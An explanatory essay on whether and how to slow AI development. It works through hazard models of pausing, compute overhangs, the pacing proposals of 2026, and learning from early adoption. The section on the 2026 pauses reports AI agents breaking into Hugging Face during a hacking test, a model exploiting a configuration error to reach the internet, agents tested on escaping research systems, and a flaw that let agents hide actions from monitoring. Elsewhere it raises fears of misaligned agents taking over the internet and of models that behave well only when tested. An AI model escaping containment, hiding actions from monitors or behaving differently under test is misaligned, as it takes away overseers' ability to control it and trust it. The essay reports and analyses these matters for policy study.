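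Even that pace can be too slow. To keep the final model under the 4.9 percent cap, its state hazard has to fall by a factor of about 57, which takes 5.8 halvings. These would take more than 17 months even if all computing power went to safety from the first day. No company could do that, because it would have no computing power left to build the final model.

These limits follow from Gan's assumptions of a square root and an even split. If learning rose in proportion to computing power, the same 20-fold increase would halve the hazard in about 12 days, and a company could make its system safer by adding computing power, with hardly any delay. The case for slowing AI therefore depends on safety research having a bottleneck that more computing power doesn't remove. Researchers may be short of good ideas, or may need to watch a system for months to see how it behaves.

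Laws and institutions also have such bottlenecks, which have little to do with computing power. A legislature has to hold hearings, a new agency has to hire staff, and courts have to settle what the rules mean. More money helps the agency hire, but it does little to speed up hearings or court rulings.

### What is known about safety research

Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe. Researchers can count how often a model misbehaves in tests and show that a new method makes this rarer. They can't convert these results into a hazard rate, because they don't know how closely the misbehavior in tests resembles the behavior that would cause a catastrophe. The effect of safety measures is easier to measure in aviation, because enough planes have crashed for engineers to see whether a measure reduced crashes.

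According to Gan, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that safety researchers can now achieve much more than they could a few years ago because they have better models. He also thinks a slowdown could give them another year or two. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues warned that safety research was lagging behind the dangers. The two views are compatible, because research can speed up and still fall further behind. The test for delay depends only on how much protection another month would add.

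Amodei's argument also poses a problem for anyone who wants to slow down early. If better models make safety research more productive, slowing the technology gives up some progress in safety.

### Does protection need the dangerous technology first?

Suppose safety knowledge has two sources, so that

S = σ × t + c × F.

The first term grows with time at a rate σ, regardless of what happens to the technology. The second grows only as the technology advances, because researchers need access to each new system to learn about it. A fast society and a slow one therefore have the same c × F when they reach a given level. Only the first term gives the slow society an advantage, so only σ belongs in the test for delay. If all safety knowledge came from the second term, the hazard at each level would not depend on the date, and slowing down would again only add exposure.

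This makes past progress a poor guide to what a slowdown would achieve. Over the past decade, AI safety researchers have had both time and a steady supply of new models, and their record doesn't show how much of their progress came from each. If three quarters of Gan's learning rate came from having new models to study, a year's delay would lower the probability of catastrophe to 67 percent, not 40 percent. Researchers could try to separate the two effects by tracking the safety of a single model that stays in use while they keep working on it. Continued improvement would be evidence of a substantial σ, although some of it might come from wider use rather than time.

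Knowledge can also go out of date. Gan considers a 12-month delay at the start in which the company moves its research computing power into safety. If everything it learns still applies to later models, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 percent. If half of what it knows stops being useful by the end of the takeoff, the probability falls only to about 31 percent. Early work can therefore be worth doing even if some of it doesn't carry over. Bostrom has suggested that safety research may become more productive once stronger systems exist, which would affect when a delay does the most good.

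Preparing for pandemics shows why the two sources can differ so much. Before a new disease appears, a country can improve the ventilation in its buildings, monitor its wastewater and stockpile masks, all of which work against many pathogens, but it can't test a vaccine against a pathogen nobody has seen. For AI, stronger computer security and a legal power to shut down a dangerous system are general protections, like ventilation. A method for detecting deception in a model far more capable than any that exists may be more like the vaccine. A slowdown before the dangerous systems arrive mainly gives people time to build general protections.

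## When does a temporary pause lower risk, and when does it backfire?

A steady slowdown adds time at every level of a technology, while a pause adds it all at one level. During the pause, safety researchers may learn more, and manufacturers may keep making equipment that will speed up development once it resumes.

### The overhang argument

An *overhang* is a stock of unused resources, such as computer chips, data or untried ideas, that builds up during a pause. When the pause ends, developers can use the whole stock at once. They may pass through the dangerous levels faster than if nobody had paused, which leaves less time to notice problems.

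This worry was prominent in the first debates about pausing AI. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that reaching advanced AI sooner would probably make the final transition slower, because a smaller computing overhang would have built up. A month later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The AI researcher Nora Belrose replied in a 2023 essay, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, that capabilities could jump suddenly when a pause ended, and that during the pause safety researchers would lose the feedback they get from trying their methods on new models.

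The AI Futures Project, which supports pacing AI, shares part of this concern. It warns that if an international agreement left chips idle and then collapsed, those chips could cause a very fast takeoff. It has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" as a safeguard. It worries less about a pause by one country, which could last only about a year. During such a pause, companies might still generate training data for later use, and engineers would keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently.

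Critics doubt that the catch-up would be so large. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group, looked in 2023 for other technologies that had leapt forward after a halt and found no clear example. A long ban on stronger models should also reduce the number of chips that pile up, because companies order chips expecting to profit from them. A short pause probably wouldn't, especially if companies could still use their chips to serve customers.

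The danger also depends on how the pause ends. A government that can stop training can usually limit how fast it restarts. If an agreement between rival countries breaks down, there may be nobody able to set that limit.

### How a wasted year can lower risk

Gan calculates the effect of an overhang in the scenario with an 18-month takeoff and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. To isolate this effect, suppose that safety research achieves nothing. The company pauses for 12 months at the start, while the stock of computing power keeps doubling every six months. It then gives development its usual share of the larger stock.

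Research speed in the model rises with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. The company therefore resumes at twice its original speed. This speedup shrinks as the company catches up with its original schedule, but it still crosses the last level about 35 percent faster than it would have without the pause. The rest of the takeoff lasts about 11 months instead of 18 and ends about five months later than it would have.

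Since the total transition risk stays the same, the change in cumulative risk, X, is

(hazard rate of the model held × length of the pause) − (state risk saved by crossing later levels faster).

The first term is 0.00235 × 12, or 0.028, and the second is 0.201, so X falls by 0.173. This lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70 percent. If computing power did not grow during the pause, the same wasted year would raise the probability to about 76 percent, so the whole benefit comes from catching up.

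The pause helps even though the takeoff ends later, because the company spends more time at a fairly safe level and less time at the dangerous ones. If every level were equally dangerous, the pause would simply add five months of exposure. A pause that begins late has a similar problem, since the company then waits with a dangerous model. Solving Gan's formulas for several starting dates gives these results:

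| Month in which the pause begins | Hazard of the model held, per month | Added to X while waiting | Saved by catching up | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24% | 0.028 | 0.201 | 70% |
| 6 | 0.5% | 0.06 | 0.24 | 70% |
| 12 | 1.8% | 0.21 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 15 | 5.1% | 0.62 | 0.25 | 83% |

The two terms are equal when the pause begins at month 12.8, and any later pause raises the risk. If the takeoff would last 36 months at full speed, a pause at the start lowers the probability by only 2.3 points, and a pause raises the risk if it begins after month 30.

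A gain of five points for a year's delay is modest, and it depends on Gan's assumption that computing power grows at the same rate whether or not the company pauses. If critics of the overhang argument are right that a pause would reduce chip orders, the company would catch up more slowly and the gain would shrink.

### When catching up is the danger

So far, the overhang has made a pause safer, but it makes a pause riskier if the hazard of advancing rises steeply enough with speed. The exponent ζ measures this steepness, and Gan's calculation uses a ζ of 1. Suppose instead that ζ is 2, so that doubling the speed quadruples the hazard, and that full speed still carries a 75 percent risk. After the pause, the company makes every advance at between 1.35 and 2 times its original speed, which multiplies the risk of each advance by the same factor. This adds about 0.29 to X, more than the 0.173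 the pause saved, and the probability of catastrophe rises to about 78 percent.

In this example, the pause breaks even when ζ is about 1.6. A small departure from proportionality would not make the pause backfire, but overloaded inspectors or untested combinations of new technologies could.

Catching up also reduces the benefit of a pause. At Gan's learning rate, a year's pause lowered the probability of catastrophe to 40 percent when computing power stayed constant. If computing power keeps growing and the company resumes with its usual share of it, the same formulas give about 52 percent. The final models then arrive only five months late, so researchers get five extra months to prepare for them instead of twelve.

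A rule about the restart can prevent this loss. After a year, the company has four times as much computing power, so it can follow its old schedule with one eighth of it instead of one half. A regulator could limit it to that share. Without such a limit, part of the time the pause gained for safety research is lost.

What the company does during the pause matters even more. Gan compares two 12-month pauses, each followed by a return to the full research share. Giving all computing power to customers from month 10 lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 12 percentage points. Moving the research computing power into safety work from month 1.5 lowers it by about 55 points. The starting dates differ, but most of the gap comes from the safety work, which makes knowledge grow about four times as fast as it does when customers get all the computing power.

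People who favor pacing disagree about when the extra time is most valuable. The AI Futures Project wants most of it late in the takeoff, when more capable AI systems could help with safety research. In Gan's main scenario, the best time for a safety pause is at the beginning. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best start moves to month 9.2. Pausing then lowers the risk to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. That three-point difference is small, given that the government might change its mind or miss the right moment during the nine-month wait.

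### Two proposals for pacing AI

The AI Futures Project published its plan in August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. The project proposes starting with measures that are simple to enforce and moving toward better ones that need more preparation.

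Its first measure is a stopgap pause, in which companies would use all their computing power to serve outside customers and have none left for training. The government would then replace the pause with either compute floors or a ban on doing research with AI models less than about nine months old, both similar to rules Gan tested. Because an inspector can hardly tell safety research from work that makes models stronger, companies under compute floors would have to publish the results of the required safety work. A company that used the computing power set aside for safety to improve its models would then be giving the improvements to its competitors.

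The project would prefer to cap the existential risk each company poses, as judged by outside assessors, at perhaps 1 percent a month. It admits that this is enormously high compared with the one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour that American aviation rules allow. The project's members are confident that strict pacing should begin roughly when AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether it would already be worthwhile.

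In September, Dario Amodei asked for something milder. "Pacing", for Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, does not mean halting the training of models. It means slowing down enough for companies to make each model safe and for outsiders to check their work. He proposes three steps:

- Each company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
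- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Laws take time, so Amodei also wants companies to set standards voluntarily in the meantime, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

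Amodei's case for a slowdown depends on what researchers would do with the time. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about controlling capable models from the weak ones they had. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can act on their own and deceive people, so he expects researchers to learn far more from them. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet. If he is right on both points, the slowdown would have to start almost immediately to come before the danger.

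The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. In the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a full pause infeasible and undesirable. He outlined a law with speed limits to prevent AI systems from entirely taking over the development of their successors.

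### A ceiling on danger and a deadline set by a rival

A government that limits how fast its AI companies advance would like to promise both that the danger will stay below some ceiling and that no rival country will take the lead. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that if American companies halted, China would need longer than that to catch up, about a year, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods.

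Gan turns these judgments into two limits. The combined hazard rate of the three leading companies must stay below 4.9 percent a month, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The limit on delay applies to every level because a rival could overtake at any of them. A company that pauses for a year uses the whole lead, even if it then catches up and finishes only five months late.

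At full speed, the hazard passes the ceiling in month 13.1 and reaches 1.2 a month by the end, about 24 times the ceiling. The company could instead pause at the start, move its research computing power into safety work, and then resume at its old pace with its usual safety effort. At Gan's learning rate, the pause would have to last 17.2 months to keep the final models under the ceiling, but the lead allows only 12. The company therefore can't keep both promises with this kind of pause.

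The company can keep both promises if it does much more safety research. In Gan's strictest plan, all computing power goes to safety for 12 months. Development then follows its old schedule on one eighth of the computing power, and safety gets the rest until the takeoff ends in month 30. The probability of catastrophe would be about 2 percent, but customers would get no service for two and a half years, which few companies could survive. In a milder plan, the company learns for 7.5 months and then divides its computing power, with about 39 percent for customers. This plan also keeps both promises, with a risk of about 8 percent.

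Both plans rely on safety research being as productive as Gan assumes, or nearly so. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, bringing the final model under the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months at Gan's learning rate. (The failed pause is also 17.2 months long, by coincidence.) The deadline leaves 30 months. If research is less than 57 percent (17.2 divided by 30) as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. The strictest plan works if research is at least 69 percent as productive. Gan's results don't show whether some other plan would work between those two figures.

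Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so a regulator can't honestly guarantee both the risk ceiling and the deadline. It can guarantee dates, by fixing the length of a pause or the shares of computing power, and accept an unknown risk, or it can enforce the ceiling and accept an unknown delay. If research is half as productive as Gan assumes, Gan's version of the ceiling rule uses up 25 months of lead, more than twice what is available. The regulator would do better to announce in advance which guarantee it will drop if safety research proves slow.

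A hazard that stays under the ceiling can also add up to a high total risk. A hazard of 4.9 percent a month for 30 months gives a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than the risk at full speed. Gan's two plans are much safer because their hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of the takeoff. A limit on cumulative risk would restrict the total directly, but meeting it would require just as much safety knowledge before the deadline.

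### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI tried a short pause in August 2026, when it slowed the training of its most advanced models. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: in July its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that its coming model, Astra, might be capable of critically dangerous cyberattacks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also shifted resources toward safety. OpenAI reported in a September post, *Path to Astra*, that it had paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until August 28.

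Anthropic took similar steps that summer. In an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Training resumed on October 1 after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and it repaired the previously unknown flaws they found. It also barred internet access during training, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. In a separate review, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses,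 including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

The September pause is a good example of a company using a halt to learn something. At Gan's learning rate, 11 days of safety research would remove about 3 percent of all later hazard and lower a 75 percent risk by about 1 point. Nobody could detect a change that small in accident records, especially since the catastrophe in question has never happened.

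Fewer escapes after October wouldn't settle the matter either. The ban on internet access could explain the drop, and OpenAI could have imposed that ban without pausing. The repairs may also do little to contain much stronger models. Companies could provide some evidence about the overhang by publishing how much computing power they used before, during and after each pause, and how quickly their models improved once training resumed.

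## Does wider use reveal dangers early enough to correct them?

Some dangers of a technology may stay hidden until large numbers of people use it, even if a pause gives researchers time to study it. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a chatbot gives out dangerous instructions, but they can't easily learn there what happens to schools once every student has one. If such problems appear only with wide use, a society that adopts a technology late also discovers them late, when the technology may be more powerful and mistakes more harmful. This is the main reason to think that faster adoption, and not only faster development, could make a technology safer.

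Economists who study the question distinguish *learning by doing*, which comes from wider use of the technology, from *learning by waiting*, which comes with time, however few people use it. Learning by doing is a reason to adopt early, and learning by waiting is a reason to hold back.

### Four things that have to go right

Early use can make a technology safer only if its harms appear while few people use it, somebody notices them, people can stop, and what they learn holds at a larger scale.

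A new medicine can fail on any of these. If it causes a rash within a week, the first few hundred patients will reveal the problem, but if it causes cancer after 20 years, millions may have taken it by then. Doctors may miss a small rise in a common problem, such as heart attacks. They can stop prescribing a pill, but they couldn't recall a live vaccine virus that had begun to spread from person to person. A trial in healthy adults may reveal little about infants.

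The argument works only if all four conditions hold. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be about 41 percent.

Early use also has to prevent more harm than it causes. Suppose a technology is harmful, and everyone will adopt it next year unless somebody discovers the harm first. Let the harm from a year of universal use be 1, and suppose that such a year always exposes the problem and ends it. A trial this year on a share x of the population causes harm of x. If the trial has a probability p of exposing the danger in time, the expected total is

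x + (1 − p).

Without the trial, total expected harm is 1, so the trial lowers it only if p is larger than x. For example, a trial on 10 percent of the population must have a more than 10 percent chance of finding the problem. If the harm is an existential catastrophe, p includes only the chance that a smaller incident reveals the problem, since nobody could learn from the catastrophe itself.

### When knowledge comes with time

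Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy where waiting is the only way to learn whether a new technology is dangerous. Each sector can switch from an old technology to the new one, which improves faster. The new technology may be harmless, or it may lead to a disaster at an unknown date. The disaster would damage every sector that uses the technology, and some of them would be unable to switch back.

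In their main example, society initially believes there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming. They doubled the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts to include lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. It causes damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it.

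Each year without a disaster is mild evidence that the technology is safe. If μ is the believed probability that a disaster is coming and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, μ falls at the rate λ × μ × (1 − μ) while none occurs. A planner lets a sector adopt the technology once the extra output outweighs the expected loss from getting stuck with it, so the sectors with the least to lose adopt first. The paths below solve these formulas for a new technology that grows at 2.6 or 3.8 percent a year while the old one grows at 2 percent.

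| Year | Belief that a disaster is coming | Sectors using the technology, 2.6% growth | Sectors using the technology, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | None | None |
| 10 | 13% | None | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | All | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | All | All |

Adoption is slow at first and then speeds up, because the planner tolerates much larger potential damage as the belief in a disaster approaches zero. In the last two columns, the faster-growing technology is more valuable, but it should take almost 60 years to reach every sector, compared with a little over 40 for the slower-growing one.

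This is because the damage grows along with the technology. The planner discounts the future at 4 percent a year, so a permanent yearly loss adds up to about 71 times its first-year size if it grows at 2.6 percent a year, and 500 times if it grows at 3.8 percent. Adopting a year earlier still gains only one year of extra output. Faster growth brings the first adoption forward, from about year 18 to year 9, because the new technology pulls ahead of the old one sooner. After that, the risk of getting stuck matters most to the planner.

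This result depends on the assumption that damage rises with the technology's power. When Acemoglu and Lensman hold the damage in each sector constant in their online appendix, faster growth calls for faster adoption. They think rising damage fits AI better, since a more capable model can do more harm if misused. The result also reverses in sectors where the damage is smaller than the technology's output.

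Companies left to themselves would adopt too soon, because they bear only part of the damage. In one illustration, companies count only the square root of the damage, and full adoption at the lower growth rate comes after about 31 years instead of 43. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the most damaging sectors from using the technology until a disaster looks unlikely enough.

In this model, the probability of a disaster is 20 percent regardless of how fast the technology is adopted. Slow adoption raises expected benefit by limiting how many sectors a disaster can leave stuck. It could also lower the probability of an irreparable disaster if society could recover from less widespread damage. Suppose society could recover as long as no more than a quarter of all sectors were stuck. On the slower-growing technology's path, adoption doesn't pass half until about year 35, so at most a quarter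 would be stuck before then. The chance of an irreparable disaster would be about 3.5 percent, compared with 20 percent if every sector adopted at once.

### When knowledge comes from use

The economist Joshua Gans thinks the case for delay assumes that society can learn about a technology's harms without using it. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) argues that society should generally adopt sooner if that knowledge comes from real-world use. Learning without such use, which he calls "lab learning," works for drugs and building materials, which behave in much the same way inside and outside the laboratory. It is less reliable when people change their behavior in response to the technology. Economic Policy's summary of the argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, gives misinformation and the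 disruption of education as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

The model in Gans (2024), a January 2024 manuscript, has two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of society that uses it. If everyone uses it, society is therefore certain to learn whether it is harmful.

Suppose that universal use brings a benefit of 1 per period, that a harmful technology also does damage of 4, and that the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. With a 35 percent chance of harm, universal use in the first period loses 0.4 on average. But there is a 65 percent chance that the technology proves safe and society can keep using it in the second period, which adds 0.585 to the expected value. The expected total is 0.185, so universal use in the first period is worthwhile, provided that society can stop if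 it finds harm.

The next table gives the best level of use in the first period under several beliefs. Two of the manuscript's formulas contain small errors, so the figures come directly from its expected-value equations.

| Chance that the technology is harmful | No learning | Learning from use, can stop | Learning from use, can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Universal | Universal | 69% |
| 27% | None | Universal | 45% |
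| 35% | None | Universal | None |
| 45% | None | None | None |

If people can stop using a technology, even a somewhat pessimistic society will be willing to try it, because it can learn from use. If they can't stop, an optimistic society should avoid universal use so that it doesn't get stuck with a harmful technology, while a slightly pessimistic one should adopt it partially. Gans's case for early adoption is therefore strongest when a mistake is easy to undo.

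In the model, learning from use raises expected benefit but doesn't lower risk. At a 35 percent chance of harm, a society that can't learn never adopts the technology and suffers no damage. One that learns from use accepts a 35 percent chance of a period of damage in return for the chance to find out that the technology is safe. Even if everyone would otherwise adopt in the second period, early use makes some of the expected damage happen sooner without reducing the total. The chance of discovery, p, equals the share of early users, x, so the expected damage from a harmful technology over both periods, x + (1 − p), is always 1.

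In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people find harms while they can still limit the damage. Such experiments reduce risk if they reveal disproportionately many harms for their size.

### How much a small trial can reveal

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) allows for the possibility that use reveals dangers early enough to correct them. A developer can release an AI system to a limited group, called beta testing, before deciding whether to release it to everyone. A trial on a share x of the population produces useful information with probability (x/κ)^α, where κ is the share needed to be certain of an answer. The exponent α is below 1, so each additional user raises this probability by less than the one before.

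Suppose α is 0.5 and only universal use is certain to expose a harm, so κ is 1. A trial on a quarter of the population then has a 50 percent chance of exposing it. If everyone stops once the harm is exposed, the expected damage is 0.25 from the trial plus 0.5 from the chance that the trial misses the harm, a quarter less than with no trial. If a trial on a tenth of the population were certain to expose the harm, it would cut expected damage by 90 percent. A trial on everyone would not reduce the damage in either case, so the gain depends on keeping the trial small.

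Guerreiro and colleagues also recognize that a short trial can mislead. In their model, the harm people see in the first period differs by a random amount from the harm that persists, so some uncertainty remains even after a successful test. Developers are more optimistic than the rest of society, and a regulator can't observe their beliefs, so it can't work out the tax that would make them test enough. The best policy is for the regulator to decide whether a system needs a trial and then use the results to approve or withdraw it. Regulators already run trials of this kind for financial products and self-driving cars.

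This policy maximizes expected welfare, so it isn't always the safest one. The regulator would approve a risky system without a trial if its expected benefits were large enough.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

A regulator who expects to learn from both use and the passage of time must decide how much of each to allow. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning in one model. In the model, a company chooses how far to scale up a technology at each date and can never scale it back down. The company may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than society is, because it keeps more of the gains or bears less of the harm.

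Their solution is an *adaptive speed limit*. At each date, the regulator caps the scale of the technology at the level it would choose itself, given what it knows. The cap rises if the evidence is reassuring and stays the same if it isn't. The company may always stay below the cap without penalty.

Suppose a technology can run at a small scale of 1 or a full scale of 10. Each unit of scale produces 1 of benefit a year if the technology is safe and does 3 of harm a year if it is harmful. The probability that it is harmful is 20 percent. If it is, a year at small scale has a 50 percent chance of exposing the danger, and a year of waiting with no users has a 25 percent chance. The regulator compares three plans over 11 years, without discounting.

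| First year | After the first year | Expected value | Chance of a harmful technology at full scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scale | Full scale | 22 | 20% |
| Small scale | Full scale, unless a warning appears | 47 | 10% |
| No use | Full scale, unless a warning appears | 35 | 15% |

Under the best plan, the regulator sets the cap at 1 for the first year. It then raises the cap to 10 if no warning has appeared and leaves it at 1 otherwise.

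If the company's engineers find a fault that the regulator can't see, the company can stay at zero. Society benefits, because a company that likes risk more than society does will hold back only when society would want it to. If the engineers instead become convinced that the technology is safe, they still have to obey the cap. Society loses some benefit if they are right but is protected if they are wrong. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a higher expected value in the worst case over everything the company might learn or want. If the technology has a finite number of levels, this is also the only policy with that worst-case value that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

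The guarantee concerns expected value, so the safest plan isn't always the one chosen. If a harmful technology caused a loss of only 0.5 per unit a year, going to full scale at once would have an expected value of 77, compared with 75 for starting small. The regulator would then allow full-scale use immediately, even though this doubles the chance that a harmful technology is used at full scale.

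Starting small isn't always best in other models either. *An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature* (Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues, 2024) models an investor who can't undo an investment and learns faster by investing more. Gradual investment is best only under certain conditions on how learning speeds up.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), an earlier paper that models only learning by doing, gives the reason for a hard cap and not just a tax. It describes the danger of "weak optimism," in which a company may see just enough good news to continue when society, with the same information, would rather stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo think this is natural when harms are rare and extreme, as with engineered pandemics or market crashes, because the absence of disasters makes people more confident.

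Years without a disaster are often weak evidence that a technology is safe. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a technology causes a disaster once a century on average, and an 80 percent chance that it is safe. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous should fall only to about 18 percent.

### Airliners and refrigerators

Commercial aviation has become much safer with use. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and colleagues estimate that a passenger's risk of dying fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a factor of about 39. The number of passengers grew by much less, so total deaths fell too. Total deaths matter because a technology can become safer per use and still do more harm overall if its use grows faster than its safety improves.

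Early jet airliners are an example of this learning. In 1954, two de Havilland Comets broke up in flight within three months, killing 56 people. Airlines grounded the fleet, and investigators put a complete fuselage in a water tank and pressurized it repeatedly until it tore open from metal fatigue. Designers applied the lesson to later aircraft. All four conditions held, because the harm appeared when few jets were flying, crashes were impossible to overlook, airlines could ground the planes, and metal fatigue worked the same way in the next model.

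For a crash to make later flights safer, somebody has to recover the wreckage, find the cause and force a change. Even in aviation, that can take too long. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, airlines kept flying the model until a second crash the following March killed 157 more.

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, came into use around 1930 as a safe alternative to refrigerants that could poison people or catch fire, and they proved safe in the home. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. By then, the world was producing about 800,000 tons a year of the two main types. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and governments agreed to limit CFCs two years later. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, ozone over Antarctica should return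 to its 1980 level around 2066.

A trial of CFC refrigerators in a million households would have found no harm, because the damage came from the total amount of CFCs in the upper atmosphere. The first warning came from chemistry research that didn't depend on how many people owned refrigerators. If the world had used half as much CFC by 1974, Molina and Rowland could have made the same discovery with half as much of the gas in the air. Slower adoption would therefore have reduced the damage, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

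The delay between use and harm explains much of the difference between the two cases. Suppose a harm takes ten years to appear. If use doubles every five years, the number of users will have quadrupled by the time the first victims fall ill. If use doubles every year, the number will have grown about a thousandfold. Faster adoption helps people discover quick harms sooner, but it exposes many more people to slow ones before anyone can react.

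An early warning also has to change what people do. Leaded gasoline went on sale in the United States in 1923, and the next year five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that made the additive. A committee appointed by the Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban. Americans' average blood lead level fell by 78 percent between the late 1970s and about 1990, largely because refiners removed lead from gasoline. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in 2021. People had noticed the harm early and at a small scale, but the companies selling the additive had strong reasons to continue.

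### Releasing AI in steps

Sam Altman has defended gradual public release on similar grounds. Guerreiro and colleagues quote him as saying that the only way to address AI's risks is "to ship product and learn." On this view, people will find faults and misuse in today's systems, and companies and governments will correct them before stronger systems arrive.

It is reasonable to expect wider use to reveal many ordinary harms early enough to correct them. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, users will soon run into it, and the company can change or withdraw the model. This expectation is less reasonable for harms that build up slowly. Gans notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users two months after its launch, so 100 million people would already have been exposed to any harm that took longer than that to appear.

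Stopping may also be difficult. A company can shut down a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that other people have downloaded. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools that reorganize around language models and may then be unable to go back, even if the models turn out to harm learning.

Public release is a poor way to learn about rare and extreme misuse. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, each additional user would add to the danger, and most would reveal nothing about it. A few experts who try to misuse the model under controlled conditions could find the problem with very little exposure (a large p and a tiny x in the earlier formula). Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which in April 2026 gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about its risks before releasing it more widely. An argument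 for releasing AI in steps therefore doesn't necessarily support releasing it quickly.

For AI, the hardest condition to check is that lessons from early use still apply later. A system that can recognize a test may behave well only while people are testing it, and they can't discover this problem by testing a weaker system that lacks the ability. Early knowledge can also go out of date, as it does in some of Gan's scenarios.

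In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 call for a pause seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had caused no significant harm and people had learned a great deal from scaling them up. The next month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in shows that three years without significant harm give little assurance about later systems when the systems change so much from year to year, though one break-in doesn't show that the pause would have been right.

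The breach met some of the conditions for learning. It was serious but far from catastrophic, and people noticed it, although Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI realized that its own agents were responsible. The breach prompted OpenAI's slowdown in August, but the incident behind the September pause suggests that the correction was incomplete.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test of their hacking abilities, not working for customers. The breach is good evidence that people learn about dangerous systems by running them, but OpenAI didn't have to release the agents to the public to learn from it.

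## What if the risky technology replaces a greater danger?

The simplest way for a risky technology to make people safer is to replace something more dangerous. A vaccine that kills one person in a million is worth using during an epidemic that kills one in a thousand. Delay then does harm even if nobody learns anything from early use, because the old danger continues until the new technology replaces it.

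### Counting the danger on both sides

Suppose an old technology kills 1,000 people a year, and a new one would kill 900 a year if it fully replaced it. In ten years, engineers will finish a better version that kills 100 a year. A country that switches now and upgrades in year 10 has 9,000 deaths in the first decade, while a country that waits for the better version has 10,000. Both have 100 deaths a year after that, so waiting leads to 1,000 more deaths.

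Early adopters get the mediocre version first and the better one later. Waiting can seem safer because it is natural to compare the two versions with each other, but it saves lives only if adopting the mediocre one does lasting harm, such as delaying the better one. For example, companies that have just paid for new equipment may be slow to replace it. Each year of such a delay would lead to 800 more deaths, so a delay of more than 15 months would outweigh the benefit of switching early.

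The comparison also has to be with what the new technology actually replaces. A driverless taxi prevents more harm if its passenger would otherwise have driven home drunk than if they would have taken the bus. Total harm also depends on how much people use the technology. If new cars cause 10 percent fewer deaths per mile but people travel 12 percent more miles, total deaths rise slightly.

### The cost of waiting for perfect cars

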